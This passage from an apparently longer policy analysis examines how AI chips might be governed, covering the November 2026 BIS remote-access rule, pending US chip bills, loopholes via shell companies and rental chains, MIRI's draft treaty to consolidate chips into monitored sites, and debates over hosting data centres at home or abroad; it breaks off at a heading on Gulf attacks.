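The United States already restricts some chips according to who will use them. On 19 November 2026 it brought into force an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to a foreign data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026).

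Before the BIS rule on remote access, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the new rule is meant to treat remote access more like the shipping of chips. The release also attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

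"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100-equivalents

That amount, 760 H100-equivalents, is small. By the conversion CSIS used for the country allocations, it equals about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 40% of peak speed, it would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS evidently wants to examine rentals far too small to train a leading model. It also wants to restrict the use of chips to run advanced models, for which a few hundred can be useful.

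BIS considers licence applications case by case and can approve much larger amounts, so the threshold is not a cap. BIS needs no power over the Chinese customer, because it controls the supply of chips to the data centre and can make the seller and the operator responsible for finding out who the customer is.

#### The headquarters test

As in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS looks at where the customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. The rule applies if either headquarters is in a covered country, even if the customer moves the chips to another country. It therefore covers a Chinese group's subsidiary whose staff all work in Singapore, and a Shanghai company owned by a foreign group.

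This headquarters test is practical because a cloud provider can usually look up a customer's headquarters before signing a contract, whereas it may never learn what the customer trains. But nationality is only a rough guide to danger. A Chinese company that designs car parts needs a licence for a rental above the threshold, while a reckless developer in Canada needs none. In a treaty meant to limit dangerous training everywhere, the test would mainly help decide which government is responsible for a company.

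BIS made one exception based on use, which lets data centres provide computing power for commercial recommender systems without a licence. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what each customer sees, and BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could cover a great deal of capacity, since some of China's largest technology companies depend on such systems. It is also hard to check, because many of the same chips could train a language model. An operator that relies on the exception has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is doing.

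#### Adding up across linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 900 H100-equivalents abroad:

- In one data centre, they exceed the threshold of 760.
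- In three linked data centres with 300 each, they also exceed it.
- In three data centres with 300 each and no such links, they do not.

The third case shows how the rule differs from a user cap, which would count everything one company rents around the world. BIS instead adds up what a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides to the covered companies. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100-equivalents from each of 20 unconnected operators, 14,000 in all, without its rentals causing any operator to need a licence.

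Separate sites of 700 would be a poor way to train one large model but would work well for running a finished one. The definition therefore suits a rule about training better than one about use. It also gives operators a reason to keep their sites apart. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest, and to comment on the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity.

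#### Existing services and later changes

A licence is required only if the party sending the chips has "knowledge" of the intended use. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether they are owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, from the listed countries.

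If an operator that has served only European customers takes on a large Chinese one after the chips arrive, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. The requirement also applies to American chips in a foreign-made server.

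Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". These would affect only the operator's future supplies, because BIS cannot remove chips already in a rack in Malaysia. An operator that plans to grow therefore has more reason to comply than one that has all the chips it wants or can buy Chinese ones.

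The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged, which is understandable given the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

#### Countries named in the same rule

The same rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk that someone will divert chips to a forbidden destination. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries on the American export control lists.

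A company is exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud provider can therefore import chips for a site in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian company building there needs one. The separate requirement for remote access still applies if the American provider rents more than 760 H100-equivalents to a Chinese company.

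The United States thus considers where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it. Its main worry is Chinese users, but it found that it also needed rules about places. Customer records can show who rents a chip in a properly run data centre, but they don't help if someone has removed the chip and sold it to a buyer in another country. The licence for Malaysia is meant to prevent this, and BIS evidently believes that American owners are less likely to let it happen.

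The rule also applies the headquarters test to manufacturing. BIS has reduced the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that an advanced chip for certain designers needs no licence, and the options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Without such controls, a company that could not rent American chips might design its own and have a factory in a third country make them. But BIS has much less power over chips designed and made in China, so a limit that works through American supplies does little to stop a Chinese company from renting those chips in Malaysia.

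### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rule still depends on chips being moved, or put to a different use, outside the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside its main requirement, because Nvidia's sale to a data centre there is not an export. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. The summary in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under American jurisdiction.

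The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee. That committee already had a companion bill, which Senator David McCormick had introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

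Part of the idea may pass in a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this bill now contains language backed by McCormick against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Congressional leaders plan to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December, as Political Wire also reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

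It is uncertain how far the final text will go. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the AI Overwatch Act's sponsor, described a narrower provision. Before approving exports of less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not make unauthorised remote access easier. That would add a condition to export licences, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would let the government regulate the rental itself.

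### Shell companies, joint ventures and rental chains

Limits on owners and users depend on knowing who they are, and companies can make this difficult. The simplest method is a shell company, which has little business of its own and exists to hold property for someone else. Tracing ownership to the ultimate parent works in the ordinary case, where a Chinese group openly owns a subsidiary in Singapore, but not if the registered owner is a businessman who has privately agreed to act for the group.

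Joint ventures are harder even when everybody is honest. Suppose company A owns 51% of a venture with 100,000 H100-equivalents and company B owns 49%. An owner cap could treat them in several ways:

- It could count all 100,000 towards A, as the majority owner. B could then have a 49% share in ten such ventures with nothing counted towards its cap.
- It could count 51,000 towards A and 49,000 towards B. With a cap of 100,000, A could then control ventures with about 196,000.
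- It could count all 100,000 towards both. This would close both gaps, but the owners' totals would add up to more than the number of chips in the world.

Counting all of a joint venture's chips towards both partners is probably the safest rule, since either partner might end up using all of them. The rule would need a minimum ownership share, or a cloud provider's entire stock of chips would be counted towards a pension fund that owned 1% of it. If the minimum were 25%, some investors would presumably take 24% to stay below it. The American rule has a similar gap. BIS tells companies to look into any Chinese ownership, but a 49% Chinese share in a Singapore venture might not, by itself, make the venture's ultimate parent Chinese.

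The size of a chip purchase may not guarantee that anyone knows who is behind it. Defenders of limits based on the owner or user can argue that a buyer of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, because it needs lenders, insurers, a large power supplier and a chip maker, all of which will want to know whom they are dealing with. The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, makes this less reassuring. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports for NPR that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company and mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between it and Nvidia. The suspicion may prove wrong, but American officials appear to still have questions about a customer that reportedly spent billions.

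With user caps, the difficulty is more often a long chain of rentals. For example, an operator in Malaysia might rent chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a reseller in Dubai, whose customer works for a developer in Shanghai. Each company may know only its own customer. BIS has tried to address this by covering "direct or indirect access", but the operator still needs every company in the chain to tell the truth about its customers.

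Training a model is easier to trace through such a chain than running a finished one. A large training run keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, so the operator at the end of the chain sees one very big job and can refuse to continue until it knows who is behind it. A developer that only runs a finished model can spread the work over hundreds of small rentals, none of which looks unusual. User caps would therefore probably work better against large training runs than against running finished models.

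Tracking chips does little to stop forbidden users from renting them, because a rented chip stays where the authorities expect it to be. The Chip Security Act, which may also be added to the defence bill, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track processors for government audits, according to Faisal. Both measures could help to find smuggled chips.

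The operator's customer records are more useful, if the government can see them. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. Voluntary reports might expose some shell companies, but they would not be enough for a user cap, because providers would report only the customers they suspect, and one that profits from a suspicious customer may prefer not to ask questions. To add up a developer's use worldwide, an agreement would need every large provider to report all its large customers, suspicious or not, to someone who could combine the figures.

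### Governments and the companies they control

A limit on companies also depends on governments to enforce it. Many would, but a government that regards its leading AI developer as a national asset may overlook a breach or help to hide it. The government may even own the chips. In that case, if the cap applied only to owners, the other parties would have to rely on figures from the state with the most reason to falsify them.

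BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. It can also cut off individual companies. A treaty organisation would have no such power unless the countries that make the chips lent it theirs, and it could hardly use that power against them.

A better answer for a treaty is to have host countries report too. If Norway reports every large data centre on its soil and who owns the chips in each, other states can compare this with what the owners' governments declare. A government that wants to hide its company's chips in Norway then needs Norway's help. It could still hide chips at home, where it reports as both host and owner. So an owner cap needs a reliable count of chips by country, even if there is no ceiling on how many chips each country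 can host.

A limit on each company also leaves the total uncapped, because owners can create new companies at will. If every company may own 500,000 H100-equivalents, one that reaches the cap can split in two, and each half can grow to 500,000. Twenty American companies could own 10 million between them without any exceeding its limit, and their government could require all of them to work on a single project. Governments cannot easily create new states to get more tanks, and when the Soviet Union broke up, its successors had to divide its allowance under the CFE Treaty among themselves.

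The remedy is to cap the combined computing capacity of each country's companies, using the headquarters test to decide which country each company belongs to. This would be the closest equivalent of the CFE Treaty's national ceilings. Splitting a company would be pointless, because both halves would count towards the same total unless one of them moved its headquarters abroad. The caps would be hard to agree on, though, because the United States has many of the largest owners, and countries with no large AI companies would want room for the ones they hoped to have.

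A cap on each country's companies would not stop a host government from seizing foreign-owned chips. The seizure would breach the agreement once the government counted as the new owner, giving other states clear grounds to respond, but the government would already have the chips.

Owners can limit their own losses by spreading their chips among countries, but no single company is responsible for the total in any one country. If ten companies each put 150,000 H100-equivalents in a country with cheap electricity, its government could seize 1.5 million. Each company may be taking a reasonable risk with its own property and may not know what the other nine are planning, and owner caps give none of them a reason to stop.

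## Gathering AI chips into a small number of monitored sites

Inspectors can check a few large buildings more easily than thousands of small ones. Some researchers therefore favour consolidation, which means moving AI chips into a small number of monitored sites. Unlike a territorial ceiling, consolidation does not limit how much AI computing capacity a country hosts.

It is easy to confuse the number of sites with the number of countries, but either can be small while the other is large:

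| | Few countries | Many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Two countries with five large sites each | Ten countries with one large site each |
| Many sites | Hundreds of company and university sites, all in the United States | Hundreds of sites in dozens of countries |

Data centres are now spread across many countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 of them outside the United States, though not all are built for AI.

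Suppose ten countries each host 100,000 H100-equivalents, spread across 50 sites per country. If each country moves its chips into one site, inspectors have 10 sites to watch instead of 500, and no government could seize more chips than before. If all the chips are instead split evenly between two of the countries, each host could seize 500,000. By the formula for T, a host could use them to finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 59 days, compared with 293 days using 100,000.

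Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, support concentrating AI chips in fewer countries and at fewer sites. Having fewer host countries would simplify negotiations because fewer governments would have to take part for an agreement to work, and having fewer sites would leave fewer buildings to secure and monitor. They think both benefits depend on where the chips are, regardless of who owns or uses them. However, each remaining host country could seize more chips. Reducing the number of hosts would also probably require tighter export controls, which Scher and Thiergart admit might reduce American influence and speed up Chinese chip production.

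### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for consolidation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because it expects such a system to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

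With a limit this low, even small groups of chips are worth monitoring. The draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. An office with two eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, and a third server would put it over. The draft also forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid the rule, for example by splitting 150 chips into ten groups of 15.

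A cluster is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20 chips, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed this limit, although together they have only about as much processing power as two H100s.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because of how long a forbidden training run would take. Running at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. They expect authorities to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but to have trouble finding those below 100, and they accept that even a threshold of 16 will be a challenge.

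Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. To keep pace, the threshold would have to drop to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year and below 2 after two years. At that level it would cover some individual computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a restriction many governments would find harder to accept than moving chips.

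#### What moves and what stays

Most chips would probably stay where they are. A large data centre could remain in place and in private hands if inspectors could secure and monitor it. The owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored facility, but they would still own them and could use them remotely for permitted work. The plan depends on size:

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Where the chips go | When authorities expect to have registered it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
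|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Usually stay | Day 1 | About a day or less |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Not fully specified | Day 10 | 1 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Move to a larger site | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Move to a larger site | Year 2 | 4 months to 2 years |
| Up to 16 | Stay, without monitoring | Never | 2 years or more |

For clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, the draft says only that chips must leave any building that inspectors cannot secure adequately.

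The timetable is inconsistent. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find all its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities, but an appendix allows two years to register the smallest clusters. A government that used the full two years would breach the 120-day deadline. The longer period is more realistic, and the delay would do limited harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that most of the world's AI chips are in a fairly small number of large clusters, so inspectors could cover most chips within days. The clusters they found last would also be the slowest at training a forbidden model.

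#### Who monitors the sites

A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the parties' monitoring of the sites. The United States and China would also run their own checks, using everything the body learned. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips and would also use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell whether the chips were being used for forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Owners would need to give at least 14 days' notice and get the body's approval before moving chips.

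The draft prohibits a country from using so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, but it sets no maximum number. The technical body can ask for fewer. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and each could veto the body's decisions. Either could therefore presumably block a request to close some of its own sites, but other countries, such as Norway or Brazil, could not. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the job to an international agency with a 15-member council that made most decisions by majority vote. The later version is probably more acceptable to the United States and China, whose support the treaty most needs, and less acceptable to other countries.

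The draft also doesn't limit how much AI computing capacity a country or region can host. The Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world's factories make each year, but the United States could keep hosting more than half of the world's capacity, as long as the chips were in monitored buildings.

#### Consolidation as a stopgap

Whether governments need to move small clusters depends on how soon they can monitor chips remotely. If a chip could reliably report its own use and resist tampering, inspectors would not need to be on site. Citing earlier research, Scher and colleagues expect such security to take two to five years to develop, plus time to install. Until then, they see consolidation as the only feasible option short of destroying the chips. MIRI seems to have been less sure a few months earlier, when *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025)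 still listed whether chips had to be in a few locations as an open question.

The case for consolidation is therefore much stronger for large clusters than for small ones. Large sites hold most of the chips, and they mostly need to be inspected rather than moved. If registering the smallest clusters takes two years and secure hardware takes three, moving those clusters might help for only about a year. A government could reasonably start with the large sites and wait for secure hardware before making a university give up its 40 chips. But this plan relies on the three-year estimate for secure hardware, which could easily be too optimistic.

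### Small owners and military sites

Each additional site needs its own cameras, guards and staff. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night takes about ten people, so 500 small sites would need about 5,000. Ten large sites might need a few hundred, even if each had several times as many inspectors as a small one. With fewer sites, fewer operators would also have to cooperate.

"A small number" could still mean hundreds of sites. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. AI chips would initially need closer supervision than many of those facilities get, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within minutes.

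Small owners have little reason to give up their chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that put their chips in large data centres. Governments could also offer them cheap access to publicly funded computing, so they would not need to buy chips. Scher and colleagues add that governments could subsidise electricity or buy the chips outright. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, buying 100,000 chips from small owners would cost about $3 billion, which a large government could afford.

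Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much harder. An army that lets foreign inspectors in to count chips may also have to let them see things unrelated to AI. But some armed forces and intelligence agencies probably already have clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and will not want to move them to a commercial site. For sensitive facilities, the draft agreement allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners.

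This compromise may be unavoidable, but it puts the lightest inspections where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. A state can use such distinctions to avoid restrictions, as the Soviet Union tried to do by exempting its naval infantry from the CFE limits. Scher and colleagues recognise that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair. Such rules might also make it less safe, unless the automated monitoring is very good.

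### Sites in neutral countries

A country that distrusts its rival may not want either country to host the most important sites. Researchers have suggested using neutral or third countries for two different purposes, one of which needs only a small data centre.

The first is to check a developer's claims without revealing its secrets. A developer could record everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the code and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat short segments on other chips, see whether the results matched, and report only whether the developer had told the truth. Neither the United States nor China would want to send such records to a data centre that the other controlled, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using one that both sides trust, possibly newly built in a neutral country.

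*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, also proposes a mutually verified data centre, as part of a scheme that it says could be possible within a few years with serious effort. The chips are likely to be a bigger problem than the location. An American company probably designed them and a Taiwanese one probably made them, so even if the site were in Switzerland, China would want to know that nobody had built in a way to copy the data. Since inspectors would repeat only small parts of each run, the site would need far fewer chips than the developers have, and would hardly change how much computing capacity each country hosts.

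The second purpose is to stop a country from leaving an agreement and then using its chips freely. Under the MIRI draft, a country must give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and either hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government that leaves to build a forbidden system would be very unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues therefore mention the option, not included in their draft, of moving key infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government withdrew.

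In theory, keeping most of a country's chips in a third country could greatly slow a violation. If a country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents kept only 100,000 at home, a forbidden training run would take it ten times as long after it broke the agreement. But the third country would have to be willing to defy a great power and strong enough to keep hold of the chips. It might also depend on a foreign company to run the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* describes a tradeoff between getting a high-performance data centre and avoiding the legal claims that other governments can make through a foreign operator. The Chinese government, for example, might consider a site in Switzerland less neutral if an American company ran it.

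The United States would also have to send abroad most of the capacity that its officials have tried to keep at home. It is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to this. Scher and colleagues list two alternatives that would leave the chips where they are. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or the parties could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The difficulty is again that both alternatives need hardware that the two sides trust.

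Shared control is another response to the same distrust. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at nearly all intellectual work. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI and would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. This could give other governments a say in how the chips are used, but the country hosting the chips could still send soldiers into the building.

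### Costs, attacks and seizure

Trucks can move chips within days, but the receiving sites need power and cooling for them. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, moving 500,000 H100-equivalents out of small clusters would require about 700 megawatts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that securing power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. Unless the larger sites have spare capacity, meeting the 120-day deadline would therefore leave many chips switched off in storage. This would satisfy inspectors, but users such as hospitals would lose computing they relied on. Scher and colleagues accept that moving chips may require new data centre capacity and want governments to prepare sites before the agreement takes effect.

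Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth moving even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored rather than on their share of the world's total. They are right that if 100,000 H100s are enough for a forbidden training run, that number will still be enough after factories have made ten million more. But the argument is strongest for large clusters or for owners who might combine small ones, and much weaker for a biology department with three servers.

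Owners who move their chips also give up physical possession. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips they have no physical access to. The comparison is fair for most work, but a cloud customer can usually change provider, whereas the owner of a consolidated chip would need official approval to move it. The owner might also have to keep medical records or trade secrets in somebody else's building. If the government later confiscated the chips, legal title would give the owner at most a claim for compensation.

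Large sites are also easier to attack. If a country divides its capacity equally among 50 sites, losing one removes 2% of that capacity, compared with 20% if it has five. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centres that train or run military AI will become plausible targets. It predicts threats from bombs, cyberattacks and tampering with supplies, and says that hostile governments could stir up local anger against the data centres and the power and water projects they need. An earthquake or a long power cut could do similar damage.

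Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as partly an advantage. They want other states to be able to disable the chips of a government that breaks the agreement, by sabotage or even military action as a last resort, and chips are easier to disable when they are in a few places. Expecting such an attack might deter a government from cheating. But a hostile state could also attack a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and the companies and public services that relied on the site would lose it whatever the reason.

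The vulnerability matters to the plan because consolidating chips does little to slow a government that breaks the rules openly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. They acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might be safer, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Because there would be so little time to react, the plan needs other governments to decide in advance how they would respond.

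Consolidation could also help a host government that wanted to seize foreign chips. In a discussion of large chip exports, Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepts that states could pool their chips to build one massive model, but argues that nationalising and combining existing data centres would not be straightforward and that dividing chips among companies reduces the risk. Consolidation would remove some of that protection. If 50 companies moved their chips into one building, the government would need to take over only that building, and the chips might already share a network. The government could seize no more chips than before, but it could use them sooner.

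Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised AI infrastructure, but argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would then probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They also suggest safeguards, such as multilateral controls and narrow legal powers. Their argument may convince readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it compares the draft agreement only with having no agreement. Governments could also choose an agreement that combines consolidation with territorial ceilings. Inspectors would still have few sites to watch, and a government that seized the sites on its territory could not gain more computing capacity than its ceiling allowed.

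## Spreading capacity among countries, or keeping it at home

In 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. The Carnegie Endowment study *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives these estimates and argues that the United States should share the next round of building with other democracies. President Trump wants American companies to build at home and has threatened to tax those that build abroad. Any limit on the largest host would apply to the United States, so a treaty's chances depend a good deal on which of these views Washington takes.

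### A coalition of democracies

The practical argument for sharing is that the United States may be unable to build enough alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid gained the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of constant supply between 2000 and 2023. Legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new data centres. Allies have some of what the United States is short of, such as Canadian hydropower, Australian sunshine, and the wind and cool weather of northern Europe. Privacy laws require some customers to keep their data in their own country, so American companies will need sites abroad in any case.

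The study's political argument is that the countries hosting the chips can tax them, inspect them and decide who uses them. It predicts that authoritarian governments will use AI for repression and hide accidents, and argues that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. Its stated aim is to shift relative progress towards democracies without speeding up construction overall. But it advises democracies to speed up permits and grid connections, which would increase the world's total computing capacity unless others built less.

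The coalition would be a loose network with no formal structure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would include the Gulf states as partners but warn against relying on them, because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the wars in their region. They also doubt that the Gulf has enough electricity. The Gulf countries together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

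Others in Washington also favour building abroad. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposes global partnerships and calls for companies and officials to rebuild the American public's trust in AI. An earlier plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) shows how unequal such partnerships could be. It recommends working with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing. It also recommends offering partners useful AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing capacity of their own.

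### Capacity that nobody abroad can cut off

Many governments want data centres at home because a country that rents its computing abroad could lose it in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, a change of company policy and shortages as possible causes, and point out that countries can't stockpile AI services as they do oil. The danger is greatest for armed forces and intelligence agencies.

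Governments have started programmes to attract or build capacity, though economic growth is usually part of the motive too. The EU has promised up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, India offers data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, and Britain offers cheaper electricity and faster planning approval in chosen areas. The EU's programme has been slow. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but construction had not begun a year later. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December that year.

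A data centre on home soil gives only partial protection. If an American company runs it, the company may be able to switch off its services from the United States. Even with a local operator, the models fall behind without updates from their developer, and replacement chips have to come from abroad. A government that wants more protection would need a local operator and a model it can run without the developer's permission. It could then keep AI services running in its ministries and hospitals for some years, though the model and chips would become outdated.

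Territorial ceilings conflict directly with this wish, because a ceiling restrains a government mainly when other countries have cut off its rented chips, and a government that wants its own capacity is preparing for that situation. Still, a well-chosen ceiling can partly serve both aims. By the formula for T, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 293 days for a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations, and it could run finished models for many public services in the meantime. With 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which count as about 227,000 H100-equivalents by the conversion CSIS used, the same training run would take about 129 days.

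### The threat of a "tremendous tax"

On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters at the White House that American technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". His stated reason was that "China will take all of them", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He also wanted the jobs to stay in the United States. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named a proposed data centre in Finland and said his administration would not allow it. But he also said companies could build abroad if they paid the tax (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers*). He gave no rate or date for the tax, and said he had not yet told his own officials about it.

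No bill, order or draft of the tax seems to have followed by early December 2026. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and the bill now goes to the House. It would probably do more than Trump's unexplained threat to keep data centres in the United States, because it addresses one of the reasons companies look abroad.

Trump's remark about China could refer to China gaining control of American data centres abroad or to Chinese companies winning the business. Finland, a NATO member, is a strange example of the first risk, and taxing American companies would help their Chinese competitors. Trump's threat to tax American-owned data centres abroad is also hard to reconcile with the export rule that his own Commerce Department had brought into force one day earlier. That rule favours those data centres by sparing American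 companies a licence that Malaysian ones need.

There are better arguments for keeping capacity at home. American regulators can set rules for who enters a data centre, how operators screen staff and what hardware comes into the building. Lawfare, a national security publication, points out that abroad they have no jurisdiction and fewer tools against spies who rent space in the same building. The Biden administration also wanted frontier training at home, as its AI Diffusion Rule showed. The powers that Phillips-Robins and colleagues list as benefits for host countries are also reasons for the United States to remain the host.

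The tax could affect some very large projects. *特朗普一句话搅乱硅谷* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), lists Google's data centres in Finland, OpenAI's projects in Norway and Argentina, and a campus in Queensland, Australia, that Anthropic leased in September. The Queensland campus has a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had counted Australia among the countries with no major publicly known AI chip site in operation. This one lease could make Australia a large host, unless the tax stops the project.

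Keeping capacity at home also requires Americans to accept the data centres. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, chose to ban them permanently, according to 凤凰网, and Rainey describes considerable hostility to them in the November midterm elections. Trump responded that communities should make the companies pay. Some may, but companies are already exploring alternatives. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing for computing work that Silicon Valley might move offshore. If a company can build neither at home nor abroad, the tax reduces American capacity overall. Trump does not want that, though people who want slower AI development might welcome it.

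### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Both views make claims about safety, and the war between Iran and the United States and Israel put some of them to the test. The main events of 2026 were:

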